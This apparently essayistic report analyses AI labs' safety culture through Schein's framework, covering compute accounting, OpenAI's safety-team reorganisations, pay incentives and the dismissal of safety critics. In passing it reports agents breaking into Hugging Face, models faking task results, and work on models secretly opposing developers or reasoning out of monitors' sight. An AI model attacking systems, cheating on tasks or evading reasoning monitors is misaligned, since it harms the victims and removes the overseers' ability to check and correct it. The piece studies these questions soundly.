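In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of current alignment techniques. People compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The technique makes models less likely to produce abuse or dangerous instructions. It also turned systems that only continued a text into chatbots that follow requests, which made them much easier to sell. A lab could defensibly count all the compute it spends on this technique as safety work, or none of it.

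Newer work raises the same problem. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded its training of models to be honest about what they have done and not to cheat on tasks. This is plainly safety work, given why its agents attacked Hugging Face, but customers also want agents that don't fake their results. The automated alignment researcher that Superalignment planned to build is even harder to classify. A system that can do alignment research can probably also do research on making models more capable, and OpenAI now has a target date for a general automated researcher.

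If a lab would have done a piece of safety work anyway, the work may still make the model safer, but it shows little about what the leaders were willing to give up. The share of compute devoted to safety can therefore mislead in both directions, and two labs with identical budgets could publish very different figures depending on what they count. A lab that counts everything with some safety benefit will report a high share without sacrificing anything, while one that counts only research with no commercial use will report a low share even if its product teams are careful.

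It also matters where the compute comes from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, under a regulator who wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe without harming customers too much. If extra safety compute comes from customers, they get worse service, and new capabilities arrive no later than before. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time. Which source harms customers less depends on how much they would gain from the finished technology, since a delay postpones those gains.

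In Gan's baseline, shifting compute from customers to safety early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Gan chose the starting risks, so the results illustrate how the model works and can't be used to decide how much a lab should spend. Two findings bear on promises like OpenAI's. Under the model's baseline assumptions about timing, safety spending should come early relative to customers' use, which is a reason not to leave most of it to the fourth year. And among the fixed shares Gan tested, committing to one before anyone knows how productive safety research will be does little harm, unless safety work also advances capabilities, as much of what labs call safety work does.

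Outsiders could check such shares if labs kept comparable records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the user, chip type, model and purpose of every computing job, and publish the totals for capabilities research and for other uses. In their example disclosures, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20% as a company slows down. They acknowledge that companies would have an incentive to mislabel jobs, and think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to detect the fall in their example. But the error is as large as the whole share that Anthropic reported for safety, so a lab could double or abandon its safety research without auditors being sure that anything had changed.

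## What does it mean when a lab reorganises its safety team?

Schein thought leaders could use an organisation's structure to reinforce their beliefs but could rarely teach those beliefs through structure alone, because employees can interpret the same organisation chart in several ways. He also noticed that founders have strong opinions about structure. Some want checks and balances so that no unit can act alone, while others want each unit to work independently. Ken Olsen wanted strong managers to negotiate with one another, and he repeatedly redesigned DEC to suit its latest problems.

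AI labs can keep safety staff in a separate team that judges other people's models, or place them among the people who build the models. Since 2024, OpenAI has moved away from separate teams. Its leaders say this gives safety staff more influence, while critics say it leaves nobody free to object. The new organisation charts are consistent with both views. Anthropic, which has a better reputation for caution, has organised its safety research in much the same way.

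### OpenAI's changes since 2024

At the end of 2023, OpenAI divided its safety work mainly by how far off the danger was. Safety Systems dealt with products already on sale, Preparedness assessed whether the next models could help cause a catastrophe, and Superalignment studied how to control models much smarter than people. Another team, AGI Readiness, advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

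| Date | What changed | Where the work went | What the previous leader did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI closed Superalignment | Other research teams | Jan Leike joined Anthropic |
| July 2024 | Preparedness got a new head | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over | Aleksander Madry moved to other research at OpenAI |
| October 2024 | OpenAI closed AGI Readiness | Economic research went to the chief economist, the rest to other teams | Miles Brundage left |
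| By April 2025 | Candela gave up Preparedness | The Safety Advisory Group took over governance | Candela moved to healthcare |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI closed Mission Alignment | Its seven staff joined other teams | Joshua Achiam became chief futurist, then left in July |
| July 2026 | Safety teams moved under Mia Glaese | A joint research and safety organisation | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, left |
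| Late July 2026 | OpenAI disbanded Preparedness, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | Subject specialists under Saachi Jain | Unclear |

When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, it told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its research. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over the alignment work and left for Anthropic less than three months later.

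AGI Readiness was unusual because part of its job was to judge the company itself. When Brundage left, he said that its economic research would go to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, but did not say what the rest of his staff would do (Fortune, 2024). According to the same article, he was one of several people who had trouble over research they wanted to publish. Two months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish on the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over publications. If he was right, the team could not speak independently even though it had its own name and leader.

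Candela went from heading Preparedness to an internship on a healthcare team, which on an organisation chart looks like what Schein called excommunication. But according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, Candela wrote that he had lost touch with technical work since becoming a manager in 2009 and wanted to build things again. Someone the company had pushed aside might have written the same, though few people would call themselves an intern to save face.

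Achiam's move is harder to interpret. OpenAI set up Mission Alignment in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* broke the news that the team had closed. (Platformer's author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.) Achiam, who had headed the seven-person team, became "chief futurist", a grander title but without the team, and left about five months later.

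OpenAI changed the reporting line for safety at least twice in 2026. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), a blog post relaying a report by The Information, describes safety moving under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security under Greg Brockman. In July, Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Glaese, the former head of alignment and new vice-president of research and safety. WIRED's Zeff, who saw the memo, reported that Jain would be interim head of safety systems. Glaese reports to Chen, so if the blog relayed the earlier report correctly, OpenAI put two managers between Altman and the head of safety systems within a few months.

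The July change came in the same week that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, which it said showed concerning misbehaviour compared with earlier models. Companies plan reorganisations weeks ahead, so the timing is weak evidence that the two events were related, though staff may have connected them.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. It said OpenAI had assigned subjects such as biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI told two outlets that it had not disbanded the team, but the newspaper did not withdraw its report. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain.

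The newspaper's account and OpenAI's denial are closer than they sound. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, first repeated the newspaper's account without asking OpenAI for comment, then added the denial and admitted that she should have asked. She points out that nobody disputes the division by subject, and that nobody seems to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether specialists who share a boss still make up a team.

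The answer matters most for dangers that span more than one subject. Suppose a model is fairly good at hacking and fairly good at hiding what it does. Someone responsible for all the risks together might be alarmed even if neither the cyber specialist nor the deception specialist is. Jain could be that person, though she also runs the rest of the safety work. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted in July that OpenAI still had a Head of Preparedness, hired earlier in the year. In its August denial, the company listed the three subject leaders but did not mention the Head of Preparedness.

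There is also evidence in OpenAI's favour. The company restricted Astra under the Preparedness Framework about a week after the reported closure, so it was still doing assessments and acting on them.

### Closer to the models, or under their builders?

Chen argued for merging safety with research because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which he said created bigger coordination problems for safety than ever before. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A separate team often gets a model so late that it can only object. Staff who work alongside the builders can change the training data or the tests months earlier, when changes take little work.

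The history of OpenAI's Superalignment team supports Schein more than his critics usually acknowledge. The team had its own leaders and a public promise of compute, but it still could not get enough chips. Being a separate team gave it very little power, and may even have made its requests easier to refuse, since nobody outside it needed its work to finish their own.

Critics object that a safety manager depends on her boss for her budget, her appraisal and her next job. If the boss also answers for research, she has a reason to hold back some objections. The blogger aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, argues that this reporting structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left. Banks usually give their chief risk officer direct access to the board for similar reasons. Chen's explanation strengthens the objection, because safety staff most need an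 independent voice when release cycles are getting shorter. Integration also makes disagreements harder to see, because an integrated team may settle them in a meeting that nobody else hears about, whereas a separate team that loses an argument can complain publicly, as Leike did.

OpenAI did at least choose a head of alignment, Glaese, to run the combined organisation. A leader who wanted to silence the safety teams could have put them under someone with no background in the subject. That is slight evidence in Chen's favour, though Glaese still reports to him.

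### What evidence would separate the two views?

Jain's position on the organisation chart matters less than whether she can reach Altman or the board without her managers' consent. One formal route is the Safety Advisory Group, which advises Altman on launches. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group in 2025, left OpenAI in July 2026. If the present chair works under Glaese or Chen, the group's advice comes from people who depend on the research leadership. If not, the merger removed less independence than it seems to have.

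The best evidence for integration so far is that GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved eleven weeks after the merger and Jain explained the decision in public. The decision could have had other causes, and it does not show what happens when safety staff and research leaders disagree. A case in which Jain's staff objected to a launch would be much stronger evidence for or against integration, depending on whether Chen backed them against Altman or overruled them. Employees may already know of such cases.

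Budgets will probably become harder to follow. Superalignment's leaders knew what the company had promised them and could tell they were not getting it. Once safety researchers draw on the same pool as everyone else, executives can move compute between safety and capabilities without announcing it. Publishing safety's share of the pool, measured the same way every quarter, would show whether the merger had reduced it.

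Changes in staff retention take the longest to show. The July merger can't be fairly judged on retention until the summer of 2027, but the earlier closures already give some indication. OpenAI had lost AGI safety staff by August 2024, three months after it closed Superalignment. That weakens the claim that integration gave them more influence, though Anthropic was also recruiting and some of those who left had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders long before.

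The departures of 2026 should be compared with those in the rest of the company. Agarwal, Heidecke, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, all left or announced their departure within about six weeks. But so did OpenAI's chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes one source who described the exits as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. If safety staff leave no faster than other employees, we can learn little about safety from their exits. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October, who should be counted separately because they did not choose to leave.

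Counting leaders is unreliable, partly because the press inflates titles. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* describes Robinson as having led the Safety Systems team since 2024, but that was Heidecke's job. A more useful measure would be how many of the ordinary researchers on each closed team were still doing safety work at OpenAI a year later.

Frequent reorganisation may teach staff to pay little attention to each new structure, whatever its designers intend. At DEC, staff stopped trying to follow the manager who launched a new initiative every two weeks, and employees who have seen OpenAI rearrange its safety teams every few months may respond the same way. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) mentions that some employees see the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability.

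### How the other labs organise safety

When Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, TechCrunch reported that he would work under Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. Later that year Kaplan also became Responsible Scaling Officer, which gave him a say in launches. Anyone who thinks research and safety should not share a boss has at least as much reason to object to Kaplan's role as to Glaese's. The main structural difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over Anthropic's board.

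Google made Chen's argument two years before he did. In April 2024 chief executive Sundar Pichai moved the company's Responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind to put them closer to where the models are built. Google DeepMind had announced its own AI Safety and Alignment organisation that February. Its safety researchers therefore work inside the lab but in a group with its own name and head, a compromise between the two arrangements.

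Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to the group that builds its generative AI products. Elon Musk has said that xAI doesn't need a separate safety department because safety is everyone's job. This is the most extreme form of the integration argument. Safety can be everyone's job in a company where everyone has the time and authority to stop a mistake, but Grok's failures in 2025 suggest that xAI was not such a company.

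These arrangements do not match the labs' reputations. Of the five, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best grade for governance and xAI the worst, yet neither keeps its safety work far from the people who build its models. The two labs differ in how many people do the work, which documents bind them and how the leaders behave, so an observer could not have guessed the grades from the reporting lines alone.

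### Assessors from outside

If a lab's safety staff cannot be fully independent, outsiders could supply some of the independence they lack. In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praised the choice of organisations but argued that they got less access than Altman had promised.

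Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. No internal safety team at OpenAI has published terms as clear as these for reporting bad news to the public.

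The assessors will find it harder to hear from staff. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a reprint of an NPR story, reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. For now, a researcher who thinks Glaese or Chen has ignored a risk can tell the assessors only if he is willing to let the company know.

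## Who gets promoted, paid and admired at an AI lab?

At Alpha Power, Schein's name for a company that supplied electricity, gas and steam, any worker who saw something unsafe could call a time out. An expert then came to assess it, which took time and reduced output. The company gave prizes for safety. Every month senior managers had lunch with three or four teams nominated for outstanding work, and the staff magazine printed photographs of the teams. Alpha Power rewarded workers and their supervisors for working safely, but the middle managers above them felt that their own careers depended more on how much they produced, so supervisors expected their bosses to praise safety but reward output.

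Schein gives no promotion figures, so the middle managers may have been wrong about their careers. Their belief still mattered, because supervisors had to act on what they expected their bosses to reward.

Public evidence can't show whether AI labs have the same problem. The published pay figures do not separate safety staff from capabilities staff, and no lab has published how it weighs the two kinds of work in promotions. The largest known offers went to people who make models more capable, but a shortage of such people could explain the offers, whatever the leaders value. We can learn a little more from who reaches the top and the kind of people a lab tries to hire.

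### When a company pays for only one task

Economists used to model an employee as having a single task, which implied that companies should use bonuses much more than they do. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains this gap with a model in which the employee has several tasks, so a bonus affects which task she attends to as well as how hard she works. In one of its examples, a school pays teachers according to test results. If teachers respond by drilling basic skills and neglecting curiosity and clear writing, the school may do better to pay a flat salary.

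In their model, pay equals α × x + β, where x is measured performance, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed salary. In the simplest case, how much work tires the employee depends only on her total hours. She will then divide her time between two tasks only if another hour on either earns her the same. If one of the tasks isn't measured, another hour on it earns her nothing, so she will do both only if α is zero.

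Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher can spend time on capabilities, which the lab measures, or on safety checks, which it does not. She is content to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides them. Beyond 40 hours, the bonus she would want for another hour rises steadily, reaching $50 at 45 hours. Her week's value to the lab is her capabilities hours multiplied by her safety hours, so a week with no safety work is worth nothing.

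| Pay and researcher | Capabilities hours | Safety hours | Value to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Salary plus $50 for each capabilities hour | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| The same bonus, for a researcher who cares about safety | 35 | 10 | 350 |

With the bonus, the first researcher works five hours longer and the lab is worse off, even before it pays her. The researcher in the last row gets satisfaction from safety work, worth $100 an hour at first and falling steadily to nothing at 20 hours. On a fixed salary she does 20 hours of it. With the bonus she stops at 10, where the satisfaction has fallen to $50. Hiring people who care about safety therefore reduces the damage from the bonus but does not eliminate it.

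The result holds only if the two tasks compete for the same hours. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best bonus for the measured task is larger if doing one task makes the other easier. A researcher may be doing both kinds of work at once when training a model to follow instructions, but not when delaying a launch to investigate a strange test result.

They also suggest that a company put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another, then offer strong incentives only in the first. OpenAI's critics rarely use this argument for separate safety staff. A company can also restrict the competing activity instead of paying for the neglected one. OpenAI does this by requiring staff on call to pause work after a severe alert unless they can quickly show that it is false.

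The labs pay mostly in salary and shares, which weakens the comparison with the teachers. One employee among thousands can hardly affect the share price, so shares give her little reason to choose one task over another. Shares matter more when staff decide together whether to support a pause that might lower the company's value. Promotion is probably the stronger incentive for an individual.

Schein noticed a problem with how General Foods promoted product managers. It moved successful ones to a better product after about 18 months, before anyone could know whether their marketing plans had worked, so in practice it rewarded them for writing plans that appealed to senior managers. Safety researchers may be in a similar position. Capabilities researchers often have a test score within weeks, but it can take years to find out whether a safeguard works, and there is no record of a disaster that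 never happened. A safety researcher's promotion therefore probably depends more on what her bosses find convincing, which makes their values more important to her career.

### What the pay figures show

American companies that sponsor foreign staff for H-1B visas must declare the salaries they offer. From these filings, Business Insider found that Anthropic's base pay for a "member of technical staff" ran from $133,952 to $1.38 million, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic cree que los nuevos empleados llegarían a Claude* (2026). That job title covers people who train models and people who study their dangers. The filings list reinforcement learning researchers separately, at $112,778 to $500,000, but reinforcement learning can make models both more capable and better behaved.

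The first three rows of the table come from salary declarations collected by Truenumbers' *Quanto guadagna uno sviluppatore Anthropic*. The last comes from the accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary, as reported in Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026).

| Staff in 2025 | Number | Average pay, without shares | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, members of technical staff, San Francisco | 69 | $315,000 | $155,605–$690,000 |
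| OpenAI, members of technical staff, San Francisco | 78 | $325,000 | $170,000–$685,000 |
| Google, software engineers, San Francisco | 99 | $186,000 | $153,000–$275,000 |
| OpenAI, all staff in Britain | 110 | $1.06 million | Not published |

The British average is probably so much higher because the accounts include cash payments that visa filings leave out. OpenAI's British staff also received shares averaging about $2 million each, and their total pay roughly doubled in a year, from $1.47 million to $3.1 million. The subsidiary employs salespeople and lobbyists as well as researchers, so the average doesn't show how OpenAI ranks its safety staff. The per-person monthly figure in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) has the same limitation.

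The salary for one safety post is public. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, to lead its work on catastrophic risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. That is well above the average in the table but below the top of the range. The advertisement shows that OpenAI would pay a senior manager's salary for a safety leader, but not what it pays the researchers under that leader.

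The terms of executives' pay can also signal what a lab values. Dario Amodei received almost $18 million in 2025, about half of it in share awards that become his only with time and once the registration for Anthropic's stock market listing takes effect, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Neither condition concerns safety, but they are weak evidence of what Anthropic's board wants from him, because private companies often tie share awards to a listing so that staff do not owe tax on shares they cannot sell. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a new class of shares for employees other than the co-founders. The shares carry votes on certain limited matters but no money, and could give staff some standing in the company, depending on what those matters are.

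### The offers of 2025

In mid-2025 Meta tried to recruit leading researchers for a new superintelligence lab. Sam Altman said Meta had offered his staff $100 million bonuses and that none of them had accepted so far. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed such offers existed and called them fairly cheap for the value these people create. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined various kinds of pay. All three accounts appear in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026). Altman had reason to make the offers sound large and his staff loyal, and Meta had reason to play the offers down before the next negotiation.

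One argument is that an employer sets pay by asking what it would lose if a rival hired the person instead. A frontier training run can cost more than $100 million, and a researcher who improves the method may save tens of millions in compute. The premium is for relieving the company's current bottleneck, so it shifts when the bottleneck does, even if the person stays in the same job.

Competition for staff explains most of what is known about the offers, including the jump in pay at OpenAI's British office. OpenAI's leaders were responding to Meta, not valuing those employees twice as much as a year earlier, and the price of the shares they granted may also have risen. So if somebody measured a gap in pay between safety and capabilities researchers at a lab, its leaders could still care about both equally. The gap could also arise because many people want to do safety work and will accept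 less money for it.

Scarcity is a better excuse for one lab's pay than for the whole industry's. Anthropic has to pay the market price, but that price is high because the leaders of a few companies all want the same people. If they competed as hard for safety researchers, pay for safety research would be high too.

In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest training run until it had stronger safeguards, so for a few weeks people who could produce evidence of safety were scarce. If the bottleneck theory is right and such pauses continue, their pay should rise even if leaders' values stay the same. No figures yet exist to test this.

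Leaders reveal more about their values when they refuse to pay the market price. When Meta approached Anthropic's staff with offers worth tens of millions of dollars, Amodei reportedly told employees that he would not join a bidding war for a few individuals, because it would be unfair to everyone else and damage the culture. Many of those approached stayed, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles*. His refusal was a stronger signal than a statement of values because he told the staff himself and risked losing valuable people.

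Staying turned out to involve little sacrifice. In June 2025 Anthropic granted Amodei options to buy shares at $2.38. By the end of the year the company valued a share at $17.66, and in April 2026 some employees could sell at about $25.91. Nobody could be sure of this rise in the summer of 2025, but staff who expected Anthropic to grow had a financial reason to stay as well as a moral one.

### Who rises, and who moves

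Anthropic is the clearest case of a lab where safety work has led to top jobs. Amodei led safety research at OpenAI before he ran all of its research, his sister Daniela was its vice-president for safety and policy, and another co-founder, Chris Olah, is known for studying what happens inside models. But Amodei also led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, so ambitious staff could conclude from his career that safety work advances a career most when combined with building powerful models.

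OpenAI's two most senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, became known for building models. Mia Glaese, who now runs research and safety under Chen, came from alignment. One leader in three is a larger share than safety staff had in the workforce, which was roughly 3% across four labs in Parmy Olson's count, and perhaps twice that if the count was too low. If labs drew their leaders evenly from the whole workforce, most groups of three would include nobody from safety. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg put Alexandr Wang, who had built a company that labels data for training AI, in charge of the superintelligence laboratory.

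Moves out of safety work are harder to interpret. Lilian Weng, who led OpenAI's safety systems team, left the company in late 2024. In July 2026 she resigned from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, saying that she was exhausted. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), news came out two days later that she was returning to OpenAI to lead research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Someone who knows how safeguards fail may be a good choice for such dangerous work. But staff could also conclude that OpenAI's most important jobs are now in making models more capable, and that safety specialists have to change fields to get them.

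Some earlier leaders of OpenAI's safety work moved to other jobs there, and others, such as Jan Leike, left for Anthropic. The moves to Anthropic suggest that safety specialists expected more influence there, though its shares were also gaining value quickly. These are only a few well-known people, and outsiders don't know how often ordinary researchers move between safety and other work, or whether those who do are promoted sooner.

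Anthropic also recruits people from capabilities work elsewhere. 新智元 lists Anthropic's prominent recruits of 2026, including Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures. Most of the others on the list are engineers, executives or economists, and few built their reputations on AI safety. Journalists choose famous names for such lists, so the list may be better evidence of whom the industry admires than of whom Anthropic values.

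### Publishing and credit

Publishing is a reward for researchers because it earns them respect outside the company and helps them find their next job, but labs increasingly restrict it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that a former researcher called being unable to publish a career killer. Google DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year.

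Such rules may help safety researchers, whose results are usually less useful to competitors, become the best-known scientists at a lab that keeps its training methods secret. But a safety paper can embarrass the company in a way that a paper on training cannot, and former OpenAI staff have complained of trouble publishing such work. Counting the papers a lab releases will not settle whether safety researchers benefit, because the papers it refused to release would be more informative.

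Outsiders can see very little of how the companies give credit internally. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 named contributors by area and listed alignment alongside the initial training of the model. The list acknowledges the people who did the work but doesn't show how managers appraised them. Press accounts of OpenAI describe a launch party for GPT-4o and researchers using the company's chat system to celebrate a mathematical result. None describes a lunch like Alpha Power's, with a prize for an engineer who stopped a test.

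### Hiring people who fit

Schein thought hiring was one of the subtlest ways leaders pass on their assumptions, because they credit candidates who resemble current staff with qualities that justify hiring them. DEC and Ciba-Geigy, the European chemical firm called the "Multi Company" in his 1990 article, could each describe their choices as simply hiring the best, though their criteria differed. DEC looked for people who were clever, articulate, tough and independent, while Ciba-Geigy hired clever, very well-educated people who would fit its more structured culture.

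Anthropic now asks job candidates a blunt question about money, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, because Amodei worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons. The question is a weak test of motive, since anyone who wants the job can guess the right answer, especially now that the press has reported the question. But Anthropic's own employees also hear it discussed, which reminds them what their chief executive worries about. Interviewers who have to ask every candidate about money will probably remember his concern longer than they would a speech about the mission.

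Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its mission helps it recruit, and warns that rapid growth or the departure of senior staff could weaken its culture, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. The success that makes its shares valuable also attracts the people Amodei is worried about. Lower salaries would deter them, but would also deter parents with mortgages who believe in the mission.

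A resignation can reveal more about someone's motives than an interview. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about the speed of the race. Truenumbers reports that he left in his fourth month at Anthropic and lost all his shares, which start to vest after six months. His choice is strong evidence that he believed what he wrote, but it doesn't follow that colleagues who stayed care less. Some have years of unvested shares to lose and others have already sold enough to speak freely, which may affect how they act.

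Hiring choices matter unusually much at Anthropic because so few people have been there long. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, so at least 82% had joined in the previous 21 months. Rapid hiring could also explain why the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers is only 0.8 years, which 宁明亮Seerning cites as a sign that high pay goes with high turnover. The same data show that the number of researchers grew by about 150%. If that growth took a year, at least 60% of them were newcomers, and the median would be below one year even if nobody had left. Meta did have substantial turnover, with 785 research scientists leaving in a year and 778 arriving.

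New people on this scale could dilute a culture, or strengthen it if they already agreed with it. A survey might find that nearly all of Anthropic's staff share its leaders' view of AI risk, but it would not show whether the leaders taught them this view or hired people who already held it. Schein counts both as ways of passing on a culture. The difference matters for safety because a lab that selects believers in its strategy will employ few people inclined to question it. Somebody who thinks no company should build such systems will probably not apply, or may fail the interview.

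OpenAI may have a different gap, the lack of colleagues from aviation or nuclear safety that David Robinson complained about. The company hires for speed and technical brilliance, and few people from those fields would have the record its interviewers look for. Schein thought a company could not tell how much its own assumptions were guiding its recruiters unless an outsider took part in the hiring. OpenAI could find out by putting an aviation or nuclear safety engineer on its interview panels for a few months and listing the candidates the panel disagreed on.

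## What happens when a lab dismisses a critic?

A company also shapes its membership by deciding who has to leave. Schein calls pushing someone out "excommunication", the church's term for expelling a person from the community of believers. Every group has to decide who belongs, and staff who see a colleague pushed out learn what could get them pushed out too.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had wanted outsiders to see more of its work. The company says the researchers broke its rules on sensitive information, while they say it punished them for their safety work. The public evidence does not settle who is right. It does suggest that the dismissals made some colleagues more careful about what they say, though most of the direct testimony comes from the three researchers.

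### How leaders treat defiance

Schein thought that leaders reveal most about how they see other people when a subordinate defies them. At DEC, Ken Olsen put up with constant argument but was much less forgiving of deceit. He threatened to dismiss managers for secretly padding their orders to the factory, but not for disagreeing with him. His staff could tell dissent from misconduct because they had seen him treat the two differently.

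The bank president who laughed at a subordinate's presentation may have been laughing only at the mistakes in it, but his staff didn't have enough experience with him to tell. Similarly, if a lab dismisses an outspoken researcher for a real offence, colleagues may conclude that the outspokenness was the reason, because they already know about it and may never learn the details of the offence.

### Earlier dismissals

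In late 2020, managers at Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its Google authors' names. She asked who had objected and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, and complained about an email in which she had criticised the company to colleagues. Gebru says that Google fired her. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest, and Sundar Pichai apologised for an episode that had led some staff to question their place at the company. In February 2021, Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

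In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on it, after an investigation into leaks. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman five months earlier. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also said in an interview that OpenAI told him he was being fired rather than warned because he had sent the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

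Mitchell, Aschenbrenner and the researchers of 2026 all lost their jobs under rules about company information. One explanation is that critics talk to outsiders more than other staff do, and so are more likely to pass on something they shouldn't. Another is that the rules are so broad that many researchers sometimes break them, so a manager who already wants to remove someone can easily find a breach. To choose between these explanations, an outsider would have to know what happens to people who break the same rules but never criticise the company.

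### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not hold them to the promise, except where the company had made a matching promise to them.

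Altman may well have signed without reading closely. Schein warned that a procedure can teach staff something even if leaders never thought about it. The secrecy clause delayed that lesson at OpenAI, because employees who stayed had little chance to learn about the agreements until the press reported them. Then everyone learned at once that the company had been buying silence. Two months later Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had also contained promises not to criticise it, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

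### The dismissals of October 2026

The three researchers had spent the summer on related problems. AI models that reason in steps write those steps down, and people can read them for signs of misbehaviour. In a 2025 paper they led, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak argued that companies should preserve this ability, known as monitorability. By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing designs for models that would reason for longer and write down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and then helped write a similar proposal inside OpenAI.

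Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and Greenblatt worked on the inquiry as a contractor. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the head of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Jasmine Wang was one of the people behind the July letter on pacing AI development.

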